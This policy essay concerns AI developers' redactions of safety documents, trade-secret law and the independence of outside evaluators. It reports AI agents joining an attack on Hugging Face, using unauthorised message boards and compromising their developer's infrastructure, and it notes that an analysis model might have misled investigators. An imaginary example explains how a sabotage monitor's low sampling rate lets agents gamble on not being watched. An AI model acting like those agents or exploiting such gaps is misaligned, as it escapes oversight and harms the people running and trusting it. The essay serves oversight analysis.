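### Hattingh's procedure

American state law gives readers of a system card no comparable route. Hattingh proposes that AI transparency laws add one, with four steps:

1. The developer submits its redactions and its justification for them to the state's attorney general.
2. The attorney general evaluates the claims against the standard in the law.
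3. If the attorney general disputes a claim, the developer gets a hearing and can suggest other ways of informing the public.
4. The developer's corrected document is released.

Legislators could make the review mandatory or optional, set the developer's burden of proof, or assign the review to an independent administrative body. Precedents include federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking, which require firms to defend their secrets if challenged. Under the federal rules, members of the public can petition for a challenge.

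The standard in step 2 would include Hattingh's public-interest exception, so trade secrecy alone could not justify deleting information the public needs about catastrophic risks. Lawmakers could also set fixed rules for some categories, such as always keeping model weights secret and publishing descriptions of testing techniques where readers need them to judge the tests.

Hattingh argues that the burden on developers would be light. Unless somebody contests a redaction, the exception applies only when the developer itself concludes that the public needs the secret, that it can't inform the public in any other way, and that no other ground for redaction applies. This also makes the exception weak on its own, because the developer applying it has a conflict of interest. Hattingh accepts that without a way to challenge redactions, the exception might make little difference to what developers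 delete. He still considers it the more important of his two reforms, because it would affect how much secrecy companies can later claim they expected.

### One imaginary redaction

Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework which says that software monitors its AI agents for sabotage while they write code inside the company. The developer deletes the next paragraph, citing trade secrecy. According to the deleted paragraph, the monitor reads 5% of the agents' sessions, because reading them all would cost too much, and it selects sessions in which certain commands appear. When staff planted acts of sabotage in sessions that the monitor read, it caught 70% of them.

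Together, these facts mean that if the commands were no better than chance at picking out sabotage, the monitor would catch 70% of 5%, or 3.5%, of all attempts. A reader of the published framework would not know this.

The attorney general receives the full text and evaluates each fact with the help of a technical adviser. At the hearing the developer changes some of its arguments. It says future agents might learn the 5% figure from the published document and gamble on not being watched, and offers a vaguer figure instead. It also admits that its real reason for hiding the commands is security. It shows that the catch rate is a trade secret, because rivals could use it to decide whether the method is worth copying.

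| Deleted fact | Developer's argument at the hearing | Attorney general's decision | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads 5% of sessions | agents could exploit the exact figure | accepts a vaguer figure | "fewer than one session in ten" |
| the commands it looks for | agents or staff could avoid them | accepts the safety reason | still deleted, with the label changed to public safety |
| catches 70% of planted sabotage | a genuine trade secret | applies the public-interest exception | published |

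The right to contest redactions is enough to change the first two entries. Changing the third also requires the exception, because without it an attorney general would have to accept the redaction of a genuine trade secret. Under SB 53's redaction clause, the developer could keep the whole paragraph deleted unless somebody sued.

The example also shows a problem with Hattingh's design, in which the attorney general both disputes the developer's claim and rules on it. In most states the attorney general is also an elected politician, who may welcome a fight with a technology company or want to avoid one. It would be better for the attorney general to bring the challenge and for the independent body Hattingh mentions to decide it, with an appeal to a court.

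### Trade secrets as property

Any law that forces a company to publish a trade secret must also satisfy the Fifth Amendment's ban on taking property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide case mentioned earlier, Monsanto's protection depended on when it submitted its data. The promise of secrecy covered only data that Monsanto submitted and marked as trade secrets between 1972 and 1978. After 1978, Monsanto knew that the Environmental Protection Agency could publish its health and safety data, and it chose to submit the data anyway in return for permission to sell its products.

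Hattingh overstates the ruling by saying that the Court struck down part of the law. The justices let the statute stand and left Monsanto to claim compensation for any taking. The obstacle is therefore the possible need to pay compensation rather than an absolute ban, though compensation for a frontier developer's secrets could be enormous.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is more worrying for state legislators. Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients, which the state could publish where doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The appeals court struck the law down because it thought the companies could reasonably expect secrecy, even though nobody had promised it. The lead opinion also rejected the argument that the companies had accepted disclosure by choosing to sell cigarettes in the state. That weakens a defence AI laws may need, that a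 developer agrees to the rules by entering the market.

Because companies' expectations matter so much, the early wording of AI laws is important. A law that contains the exception from the start puts developers in Monsanto's position after 1978. Some lawmakers have already proposed going further than Hattingh asks. He cites a federal liability bill under which developers who want its legal protection could redact only trade secrets that are "unrelated to the safety" of the product.

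Courts are now considering these arguments in a case about AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, has no exemption for trade secrets and applies to models released since 2022. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law takes its property. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains that judges will mainly weigh the economic damage to the company, the character and public purpose of the government's action, and whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy. He thinks xAI's case is weak on the whole, since a company can say that it filters its data without revealing how. He finds it strongest for older models, because xAI can no longer decide against releasing them.

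In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI had not said whether its datasets or cleaning methods differed from its competitors'. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge complained of "generalizations and hypotheticals". The D.C. Circuit had much the same objection to the Civil Service Commission in 1973. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which probably weakened xAI's case.

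The appeal judges also seemed sceptical of xAI at a hearing on 18 November (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found no decision as of 28 November. Hattingh expects SB 53 and the RAISE Act to be safer from such challenges, partly because they concern catastrophic risks and partly because they exempt trade secrets, though his own exception would give up some of the advantage of exempting trade secrets.

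### Delay, expertise and deference

The xAI case also shows how slow courts are. The judge ruled 47 days after xAI asked for the law to be suspended, which isn't much slower than the biosecurity board's first advice on the bird flu papers. But eleven months after the lawsuit began, the parties were still arguing about whether the law should apply while the case continued, and developers had released several new generations of models. A ruling that late can't help anyone decide whether to trust the model the dispute was about, but it can still guide later redactions if the judge's reasons are specific enough. Hearing Officers and ombudsmen could handle most disputes faster and leave the courts to hear appeals.

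Judges' lack of technical knowledge is a smaller problem than it looks. They already decide disputes about patents and toxic chemicals with the help of experts, and many secrecy claims turn on simple questions, such as whether the company has already disclosed the information elsewhere. They would struggle with claims like the one in the imaginary hearing, that a future model might exploit a published figure, but a specialist board would not do much better because nobody can test that claim reliably yet.

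A more serious objection is that judges might defer to developers. Judges defer to officials on national security because the executive is responsible for it and knows more about it. A developer has the knowledge but not the public responsibility, so judges have less reason to accept its word, though they might still do so if a security agency supported the developer. The Third Circuit has remarked that trivial details can be useful to a spy. If judges applied that reasoning to AI, it would protect almost any passage.

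Courts also depend on someone to bring a challenge. Vaughn and the widows knew which documents they wanted, but a reader of a system card sees only the redactions the developer has marked. The reader also has no right to sue over them under SB 53, which only the attorney general can enforce.

In the illustrative model used earlier, the developer gains 4 from secrecy and wrongly withholds 20% of items when nobody checks. Suppose it loses 20 whenever a judge overturns a redaction. If challengers contest only one wrongful redaction in fifty, and always win, wrongful withholding falls only to 18%. If better descriptions of what was withheld let them contest one in ten, it falls to 10%. If judges then defer to the developer in half of those cases, it rises to 15%.

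Legislators could increase the number of challenges by letting anyone petition for a review, as the federal chemical rules do, and by paying an official to contest a random sample of redactions. Neither measure would uncover information that the developer left out of the document altogether. A court would need an employee or auditor to report that such information exists.

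## How often secrecy claims fail when someone checks them

Review by auditors, boards or courts takes time, and every extra reader could leak the information. Whether review is worth the trouble depends partly on how often developers' secrecy claims would fail an impartial check, and both sides of the debate tend to assume an answer. If nearly all the claims would pass, outside review would correct few mistakes, and the main argument left for it would be that developers lack the standing to judge alone. If a third would fail, it would be hard to defend letting developers judge their own claims.

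Nobody seems to have measured how often secrecy claims fail across AI developers, but regulators of chemicals and medicines have checked thousands of companies' claims and published the results.

### Chemicals before 2016

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wants to make a new chemical in the US must generally notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand. The notice identifies the chemical and gives its intended uses, expected production volume and any test data the company has. The company can mark parts of the notice as confidential, and EPA normally keeps them secret unless it finds a claim invalid.

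GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a review by Congress's auditors, reported EPA's estimate that about 95% of these notices contained something the company claimed as confidential. EPA had no data on how often those claims were justified. It challenged only about 14 claims a year, mostly involving health and safety studies, because it lacked the resources to do more. Companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged.

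EPA had commissioned a more detailed study from a consultancy, Hampshire Research Associates, which reported in 1992. *Worse than we thought*, by Denison, a scientist at the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), summarises the findings. In a 1990 pilot, EPA challenged every secrecy claim in a batch of health and safety submissions, which Denison says the law doesn't allow companies to keep secret. In every case the company dropped or narrowed its claim. One company had reported a substantial risk while hiding both its own name and the chemical's. Asked to justify this, it gave a reason unrelated to trade secrets, saying that the health effect was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to do more research before causing "premature and possibly unnecessary concern".

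Companies also claimed secrecy more often when claiming became easier. Until 1982, EPA made them justify their claims about new chemicals when they filed a notice. About 70% of notices in the first four years claimed the chemical's identity as secret, and by 1990 the share was 92%. A separate law on toxic releases required companies to justify each claim immediately and have a senior official certify it, and it set penalties for false claims. In 1988, companies made only 23 trade secret claims under that law on more than 70,000 forms. These rules can't explain all of this very large difference, because pollution reports probably contain fewer real secrets than descriptions of new products.

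### EPA's reviews since 2016

In June 2016 Congress amended the chemicals law to make checking routine. EPA must now rule within 90 days on claims about the identity of chemicals already on the market, and on a representative sample of at least 25% of other non-exempt claims. Companies must substantiate most claims. Many claims also lapse after ten years unless the company reasserts and substantiates them, according to EPA guidance. The first were due to expire on 22 June 2026, according to Mondaq (2026).

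At first, EPA approved most of the companies' secrecy claims it reviewed. Of the cases it received up to 25 June 2019, EPA had decided 572 and approved 523 of those (91%) in full, according to a table reproduced by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. EDF found the same approval rate in a later batch of 667 decisions, and complained that 608 of the 609 full approvals gave the same one-sentence reason. Except where a claim concerned a chemical's identity, outsiders couldn't tell what the company had wanted to hide, so they couldn't tell whether companies had become more careful or EPA was being lenient.

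Companies later did much worse. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* gives the results for cases received up to 1 April 2025:

| Outcome | Cases | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| EPA approved every claim it reviewed | 6,483 | 61% |
| EPA approved some claims and denied others | 1,168 | 11% |
| EPA denied every claim it reviewed | 3,042 | 28% |
| Total | 10,693 | 100% |

In 39% of decided cases, the company lost at least part of what it had asked for. The failure rate seems to be rising. Only 150 of the 464 decisions added since EPA's previous table, which covered cases received up to October 2024, were full approvals.

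EPA doesn't explain the change. Its reviewers may have become stricter, or the mix of claims may have changed. In August 2021 EPA also began counting most submissions covering several chemicals as several cases, which gives more weight to companies that file in bulk. EPA has a backlog of reviews. The table lists 17,364 cases as still under review, but its other figures imply at most about 7,500, so the number may be a misprint.

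### Clinical reports in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the EU. Since October 2016, under its Policy 0070, it has published the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. It starts from the position that clinical data are in general not commercially confidential, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, so a company has to make a case for each commercial redaction. The procedure has three main steps:

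1. The company proposes redactions and fills in a table for each document. EMA's guidance provides columns for the text the company wants to remove, the ground it relies on and its justification, and leaves space for the agency's own assessment.
2. EMA considers whether the information is already public and whether publishing it could undermine the company's legitimate economic interests. It accepts or rejects each proposal and records the reason.
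3. The company submits a final version that contains only the redactions EMA accepted, and EMA publishes it.

The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the policy's first year, in which the agency published 3,279 documents on 54 applications. Companies proposed 454 redactions on commercial grounds, and the agency rejected 76% of them.

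The European Medicines Agency (EMA) rejected 345 redactions, sometimes for more than one reason. Companies had not sufficiently justified 216 of them, and 172 covered information that was already public. EMA found nothing innovative to protect in 61 and cited the public interest in 57. Most rejections thus came from poor justification or a failure to check what the company or others had already published. The redactions EMA accepted mostly covered ordinary business secrets, such as a product's exact composition, laboratory methods and development plans.

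PTC Therapeutics and two animal health firms also went to court to stop EMA from giving outsiders toxicology reports and a clinical study report, which the agency had already partly redacted. They argued that such reports should be presumed confidential in their entirety. In January 2020 the EU's highest court rejected their appeals. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) explains that an agency may rely on such a general presumption but can instead examine each document. A company that objects must explain, before the agency decides, how releasing particular passages would specifically and actually harm it. A vague warning that somebody might misuse the data isn't enough.

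The rulings concern requests for documents under the EU's access law, so they don't directly govern Policy 0070, but they put much the same burden on companies. EFPIA, the drug industry's European association, has suggested that EMA instead review a commercial redaction only when somebody asks for the document. That would save a good deal of work but leave most redactions unchecked.

### Why the rates vary so widely

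The table below sets these results beside METR's review of the redactions in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Reviewer and period | What the reviewer checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, 1990 | every claim in a batch of health and safety submissions | companies dropped or narrowed all of them |
| EPA, about 2005 | about 14 suspicious claims a year | companies withdrew nearly all |
| EPA, cases to June 2019 | most chemical identities and a sample of other claims | 9% of cases failed at least in part |
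| EPA, cases to April 2025 | the same | 39% of cases failed at least in part |
| EMA, 2016–17 | every commercial redaction that companies proposed | 76% of redactions failed |
| METR, 2026 | five redactions in one report | none failed outright; METR thought one too broad |

Much of the variation comes from which claims the reviewers examined. In 2005 EPA picked claims that looked both doubtful and important, so the withdrawal of nearly all of them is weak evidence about the claims it did not examine. Since 2016 it has had to review a representative sample, which makes the later figures much more useful, though they still leave out the 4,006 cases in which every claim was exempt from review.

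Companies sometimes give up secrecy claims that were valid when they made them. EPA's *Confidential Business Information under TSCA* says that some companies accept that a claim was inappropriate from the start, while others find that a secret has lost its value over time. Similarly, an AI developer's redaction may be reasonable at first but pointless months later, after rivals have published the same method. Later reviews will therefore record more failed claims than earlier ones.

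Reviewers also apply different standards. When EMA rejects a redaction for insufficient justification, the information may still be a real secret that the company defended badly. EMA's 76% rejection rate therefore probably overstates how many proposals an impartial and fully informed judge would reject. EPA's rate could be too low. Denison points out that EPA staff faced criminal penalties for wrongly releasing confidential information, while companies faced no penalty for a false claim. Those rules gave staff a reason to approve doubtful claims.

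A reviewer can overturn the right share of redactions and still be wrong about individual ones. In the illustrative model used earlier, a reviewer whose estimates of harm can be off by up to 4 would overturn 2 in 7 of the developer's redactions. That is exactly the share that should be overturned, but a quarter of the redactions the reviewer overturned would have been justified.

A high failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that companies are hiding much. Drug companies lost three-quarters of their proposed commercial redactions, but they had proposed them in only 4% of the documents. After EMA's rulings, commercial redactions remained on 134 of more than 1.3 million pages. Chemical companies now win most of their cases, but when the auditors looked in 2005, nearly every notice contained a claim. Anyone judging AI developers would need to know both how much they withhold and what share of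 their claims fail.

### Companies adapt to review

Companies that expect a check change what they claim, so the failure rate a reviewer finds depends partly on the review itself. Applications for medicines show signs of this. In the first year, companies proposed commercial redactions for 28 of 54 applications, or 52%. *Transparency* (Quigley, 2023), a presentation by an EMA official, reports that in 2022, when the agency was publishing data on Covid-19 products, companies proposed them for only 7 of 46, or 15%. EMA accepted redactions for three of the seven.

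One explanation is that companies learned which claims EMA would reject and stopped making them. The documents were also different, since many concerned boosters and new variants during an emergency. A less welcome possibility is that companies began leaving confidential information out of their study reports. Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy* reports that a senior official at the drug company Janssen advised this as the safest way to protect such information.

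Drug companies can follow that advice only so far, because they need EMA's approval and might not get it with a thin report. AI developers have more freedom to be vague, because no regulator has to approve a system card before a model's release. If they were vague in order to avoid an auditor, their failure rate would fall, but readers would learn less.

### Commercial secrets and dangerous information

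Both regulators' figures cover commercial secrets, but the hardest claims in AI are about danger. A reviewer can often test a commercial claim with a search, as EMA's 172 rejections for information already in the public domain suggest. Searching works less well for information hazards, because a list of public facts can still help an attacker. If EMA wrongly publishes a formula, one company loses money, but if a reviewer wrongly publishes a method for defeating a safeguard, people may get hurt. A cautious reviewer should therefore reject safety claims less often than commercial ones, even if companies make both equally carelessly.

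EMA's records on patient privacy may be a closer comparison. Companies must remove details that could identify trial participants, and EMA's guidance lets them choose the method. Like redactions for public safety, these redactions protect people outside the company and require a guess about what an adversary could work out. In 27 of the 38 applications where the question arose, companies completely deleted the case narratives, which describe what happened to individual patients. EMA warned that this limits what researchers can do with the reports. Companies deleted side effects everywhere in 11 applications and not at all in 10.

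Some of those differences must reflect real differences in risk, because patients with rare diseases are easier to identify. They may also reflect how much companies can delete when nobody rules on each passage. Companies also deleted too little. The most common fault in the final documents that EMA sent back was that companies had left in personal details or redacted them incorrectly. So a checker of safety redactions in AI would probably need to look for dangerous passages the developer failed to delete, as well as harmless ones it deleted.

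### The AI record

METR overturned none of Anthropic's redactions in either of its reviews, so Anthropic's record is far better than that of chemical or drug companies. Under EPA's method, though, one of the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report would count as a partial failure.

Five redactions are too few to support much of a conclusion. If 28% of Anthropic's redactions deserved to fail outright, the same as EPA's rate of full denials, a random five would still all survive about 19% of the time. If the true rate were as high as EMA's 76%, all five would survive less than 0.1% of the time, so the result counts against the idea that Anthropic redacts as carelessly as drug companies did in 2016.

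But these five weren't a random sample. Anthropic wrote the documents, invited METR and asked it to comment on the redactions. A company with weak reasons for its redactions would be less likely to invite a reviewer, and one that expects a review has reason to redact carefully. The results also come from a single developer, so they don't show how often other developers' claims would fail.

METR's balancing test was also more lenient than EMA's, because METR could agree with a deletion even if the published label was slightly wrong. METR might have rejected more deletions if, like EMA, it had rejected every one whose stated reason was inadequate.

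METR didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to leave out facts without marking a gap, so the failure rate for unmarked omissions is unknown.

### A public log of claims

Much better evidence would not be hard to collect. Each developer could keep a public log of every redaction in its safety documents. An entry would give the document, the general subject of the deleted passage, the reason for deleting it and a date on which the claim lapses unless the developer renews it. An outside reviewer with the full text would record whether the claim survived, survived in part, needed a different label or failed, and why. EMA's justification tables already contain most of this information, and EPA publishes a similar spreadsheet of its decisions. EPA gave the same one-sentence reason 608 times, though, and a useful log would need more informative reasons.

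The log should record grounds separately because an overall rate can conceal the most important pattern. In this invented example, two developers have the same record overall:

| | Trade secret claims that failed | Public safety claims that failed | All claims that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 9 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 40 |
| Developer B | 0 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 9 of 40 |

Developer A overstates its trade secrets, as many companies do. Developer B's safety claims are unreliable, which is much more worrying because readers are most inclined to trust safety as a reason for secrecy.

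Reviewers would have to choose claims at random, or check all of them. With a random sample of 100, they could measure a failure rate of 30% to within about 9 percentage points, enough to distinguish it from 10%. At five redactions per report, that would take 20 reports, so the first useful figures would probably have to combine several developers or several years. The sample should also include unmarked omissions, which reviewers could count by comparing internal and published documents on a few topics chosen at random.

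A log entry such as "data filtering, public safety" would reveal about as much as the description that SB 53 already requires, even though developers might object that a log would point attackers to the most sensitive passages. The reviewer could hold back the few entries that are themselves dangerous and publish only how many there are.

If fewer than one in twenty claims failed and few important facts were missing, that would be strong evidence that outside review adds little accuracy. If three in ten failed, as in EPA's recent cases, it would be hard to argue that developers judge these questions well enough alone. The most informative sample would come from documents that companies have already published, because developers redacted most of them without expecting anyone to check. A reviewer could start with the unredacted copies that SB 53 requires developers to keep, if the developers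 agreed or legislators gave the reviewer access.

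## Whether reviewers can be independent of the firms that grant access

A reviewer could start such a log as soon as a developer opened its files, but the developer could withdraw access after a report it disliked. Apart from the European Commission, which can appoint its own experts, hardly anyone can make a developer admit an evaluator it doesn't want. Evaluators who hope to return therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the company they are judging. By Thompson's definition this is a conflict of interest, even if it never influences a report.

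Defenders of invited reviewers reasonably argue that evaluators need a reputation for honesty as much as they need access. Developers invite outsiders because readers don't fully trust a company's own account, so an evaluator known for flattery would be useless to them. But reputation mostly deters large lapses. Hiding a serious danger could ruin an evaluator, while nobody outside would notice a softened sentence or a redaction that the evaluator chose not to contest. The dispute is mainly about how much these small concessions add up to, which depends on the terms of each engagement, especially who has *editorial control*, the power to decide what a report says and whether it is published.

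### The terms of five engagements

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that evaluators could publish freely if they had tested a model after its release, but needed approval to publish results from pre-release testing (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*). It also said it had the final say over what went into its system cards. The table compares five engagements from 2026. The last row covers OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test or study AI models.

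| Engagement | Who paid | What evaluators could see | Who could redact | Could evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May | METR's policy is to take no fee | internal models and private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | each company, for its own non-public information | yes, where METR thought them highly relevant |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | METR's policy is to take no fee | the model, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | OpenAI, which had to approve the text | METR disclosed the approval right and its effect on the text |
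| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident, August | no fee; about $400,000 of free model use | about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, nine researchers | OpenAI, for any non-public information | yes |
| METR and Redwood's pilot review at OpenAI, October | METR's policy is to take no fee | internal code, documentation, some technical staff | OpenAI, for sensitive information | not independently |
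| OpenAI's four agreements, 16 November | unclear; OpenAI supplies some of the computing | selected models, data and staff, varying by assessor | OpenAI, for confidential information | Apollo can; less clear for the others |

The Frontier Risk Report gave companies the least control over the text. METR explains that they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. But any company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't know whether any others started and left besides the four that stayed.

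When companies withdraw from evaluation without disclosure, the published results can mislead readers even if each one is accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators assess 20 companies and find serious problems at 6. If 3 of those 6 withdraw and their results go unpublished, readers see serious problems at 3 of 17 companies, or 18% instead of 30%.

METR also admitted that its need for good relationships with companies affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and considers the pilot an improvement on earlier arrangements, but it says it did not design the process to provide robust accountability.

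The illustrative model used earlier shows roughly how a high bar for objecting affects review. In that model, the developer wrongly withholds items whose publication would do harm of 6 to 10 and bring a benefit of 10. Suppose a reviewer knows the harm exactly but objects only when the benefit exceeds it by more than 2. The reviewer then objects to withholding the items with harm between 6 and 8 but not those between 8 and 10. Wrongful withholding falls from 20% of items to 10%, and the average loss per item falls from 0.40 to 0.10, because only the smaller mistakes remain. A moderately high bar is therefore less harmful than it sounds. But if the reviewer demands a margin of 4, the review changes nothing, even though the reviewer could sincerely report that no redaction was worth contesting.

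OpenAI had much more power over the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. METR worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and cautioned them not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

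In its defence, METR argued that companies can reasonably check that a report doesn't give away technical secrets by accident. It said it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of OpenAI's review. That is reassuring about this report, but the informal understanding is weak protection for a future one, because a company would be most tempted to use its legal right when the conclusion was alarming.

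### The Hugging Face investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how OpenAI let them study the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 OpenAI agents had joined during a cyber security test. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They took no payment, in line with METR's standard policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

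The reviewers reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. After those two days they still had questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and it invited them back for 5 and 6 August. They then pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again for 15 and 16 August. Until that last visit they had worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They now received 1,196, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They significantly expanded and revised their report after each return. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it could have stopped after the first two days, and the public would then have had a report based on transcripts the company had selected.

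OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the data came from 7 July or later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the period as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had already said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and went on compromising its own infrastructure after 13 July, but the agreement left out both.

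The agreement listed seven questions. Six closely resembled ones that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added another, on whether the cyber test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. Three topics from METR's earlier proposal were missing:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
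- how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how to correct it.

The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. If it is even partly right, the question about a broader pattern was one of the most important.

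OpenAI allowed the investigators to describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model involved. It also limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They agreed with OpenAI on wording to describe redactions where they could. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the exceptions they noted.

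Readers can't learn from such a statement what the investigators would have found outside the agreed dates and questions. OpenAI also gave feedback that went beyond redactions, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Some of those changes may simply have improved the report. Still, a company can influence what most readers take away by changing the emphasis, without deleting anything.

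In a footnote, the three investigators admitted they knew their work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They said they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for answering questions during an unusually busy period and for sharing more data on request, and they think the investigation set a strong precedent.

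Mother Jones criticised the initial two-day limit and the investigators' heavy reliance on AI agents to analyse the material, and called the investigation "not exactly a complete study". The magazine disclosed its own conflict of interest, which is that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Its criticism of the reliance on AI agents still seems fair. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model lied to them or misled them. They therefore depended on OpenAI for their main tool as well as for permission and data.

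The report still contains plenty that must have been unwelcome to OpenAI, which counts in the investigators' favour. The footnote is harder to weigh because they didn't identify the judgement calls it refers to, so readers know that fear of losing access had some effect but not where.

### The dispute of October 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and the company said assessors should have "editorial independence". OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors on 22 September. They give developers time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

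The companies were much less generous in private negotiations. In October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies had been seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators working on site could carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

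Anthropic replied that Reuters' description didn't accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said it had made clear, in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while those firms learned how its models work and built a relationship with it. One of Reuters' sources said that talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have evolved by 8 October.

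Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators makes some sense, since a newcomer is more likely to reveal a secret by accident. But it gives new evaluators an incentive to be agreeable, because they can escape the approval rule by gaining the company's trust. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator will be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and the terms for its access and reporting were still unsettled in October. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, Faculty's early reports may need Anthropic's approval.

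OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Two weeks later, evaluators described an engagement with stricter terms. Soni and Mehraj of Reuters report that METR and Redwood had each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's internal systems between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received their full 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expected greater transparency in future.

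The review took place before OpenAI's September promises, so it didn't break them. But it overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation, in which METR and Redwood could tell readers about redactions. The same evaluators were working for the same company under quite different rules. When companies settle terms case by case, outsiders can't assume that one engagement's protections apply to another.

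The evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in September, in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. A common position makes it harder for a developer to pick whichever evaluator accepts the weakest terms, but it works only if evaluators turn down offers that fall short. Refusing means giving up access that nobody else may get. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

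### The agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced its agreements with the four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed and are better than most earlier ones. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes them, a team of six will spend four months working within OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

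The terms are stricter for information Apollo gets from employees. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is a sensible way to treat hearsay. OpenAI also decides in advance which employees the assessors may talk to freely. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

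The other agreements are narrower or vaguer. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for about six weeks and can't share results about internal-only models with the public, according to Mowshowitz. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but the possibility of another such offer would be a strong secondary interest under Thompson's scheme.

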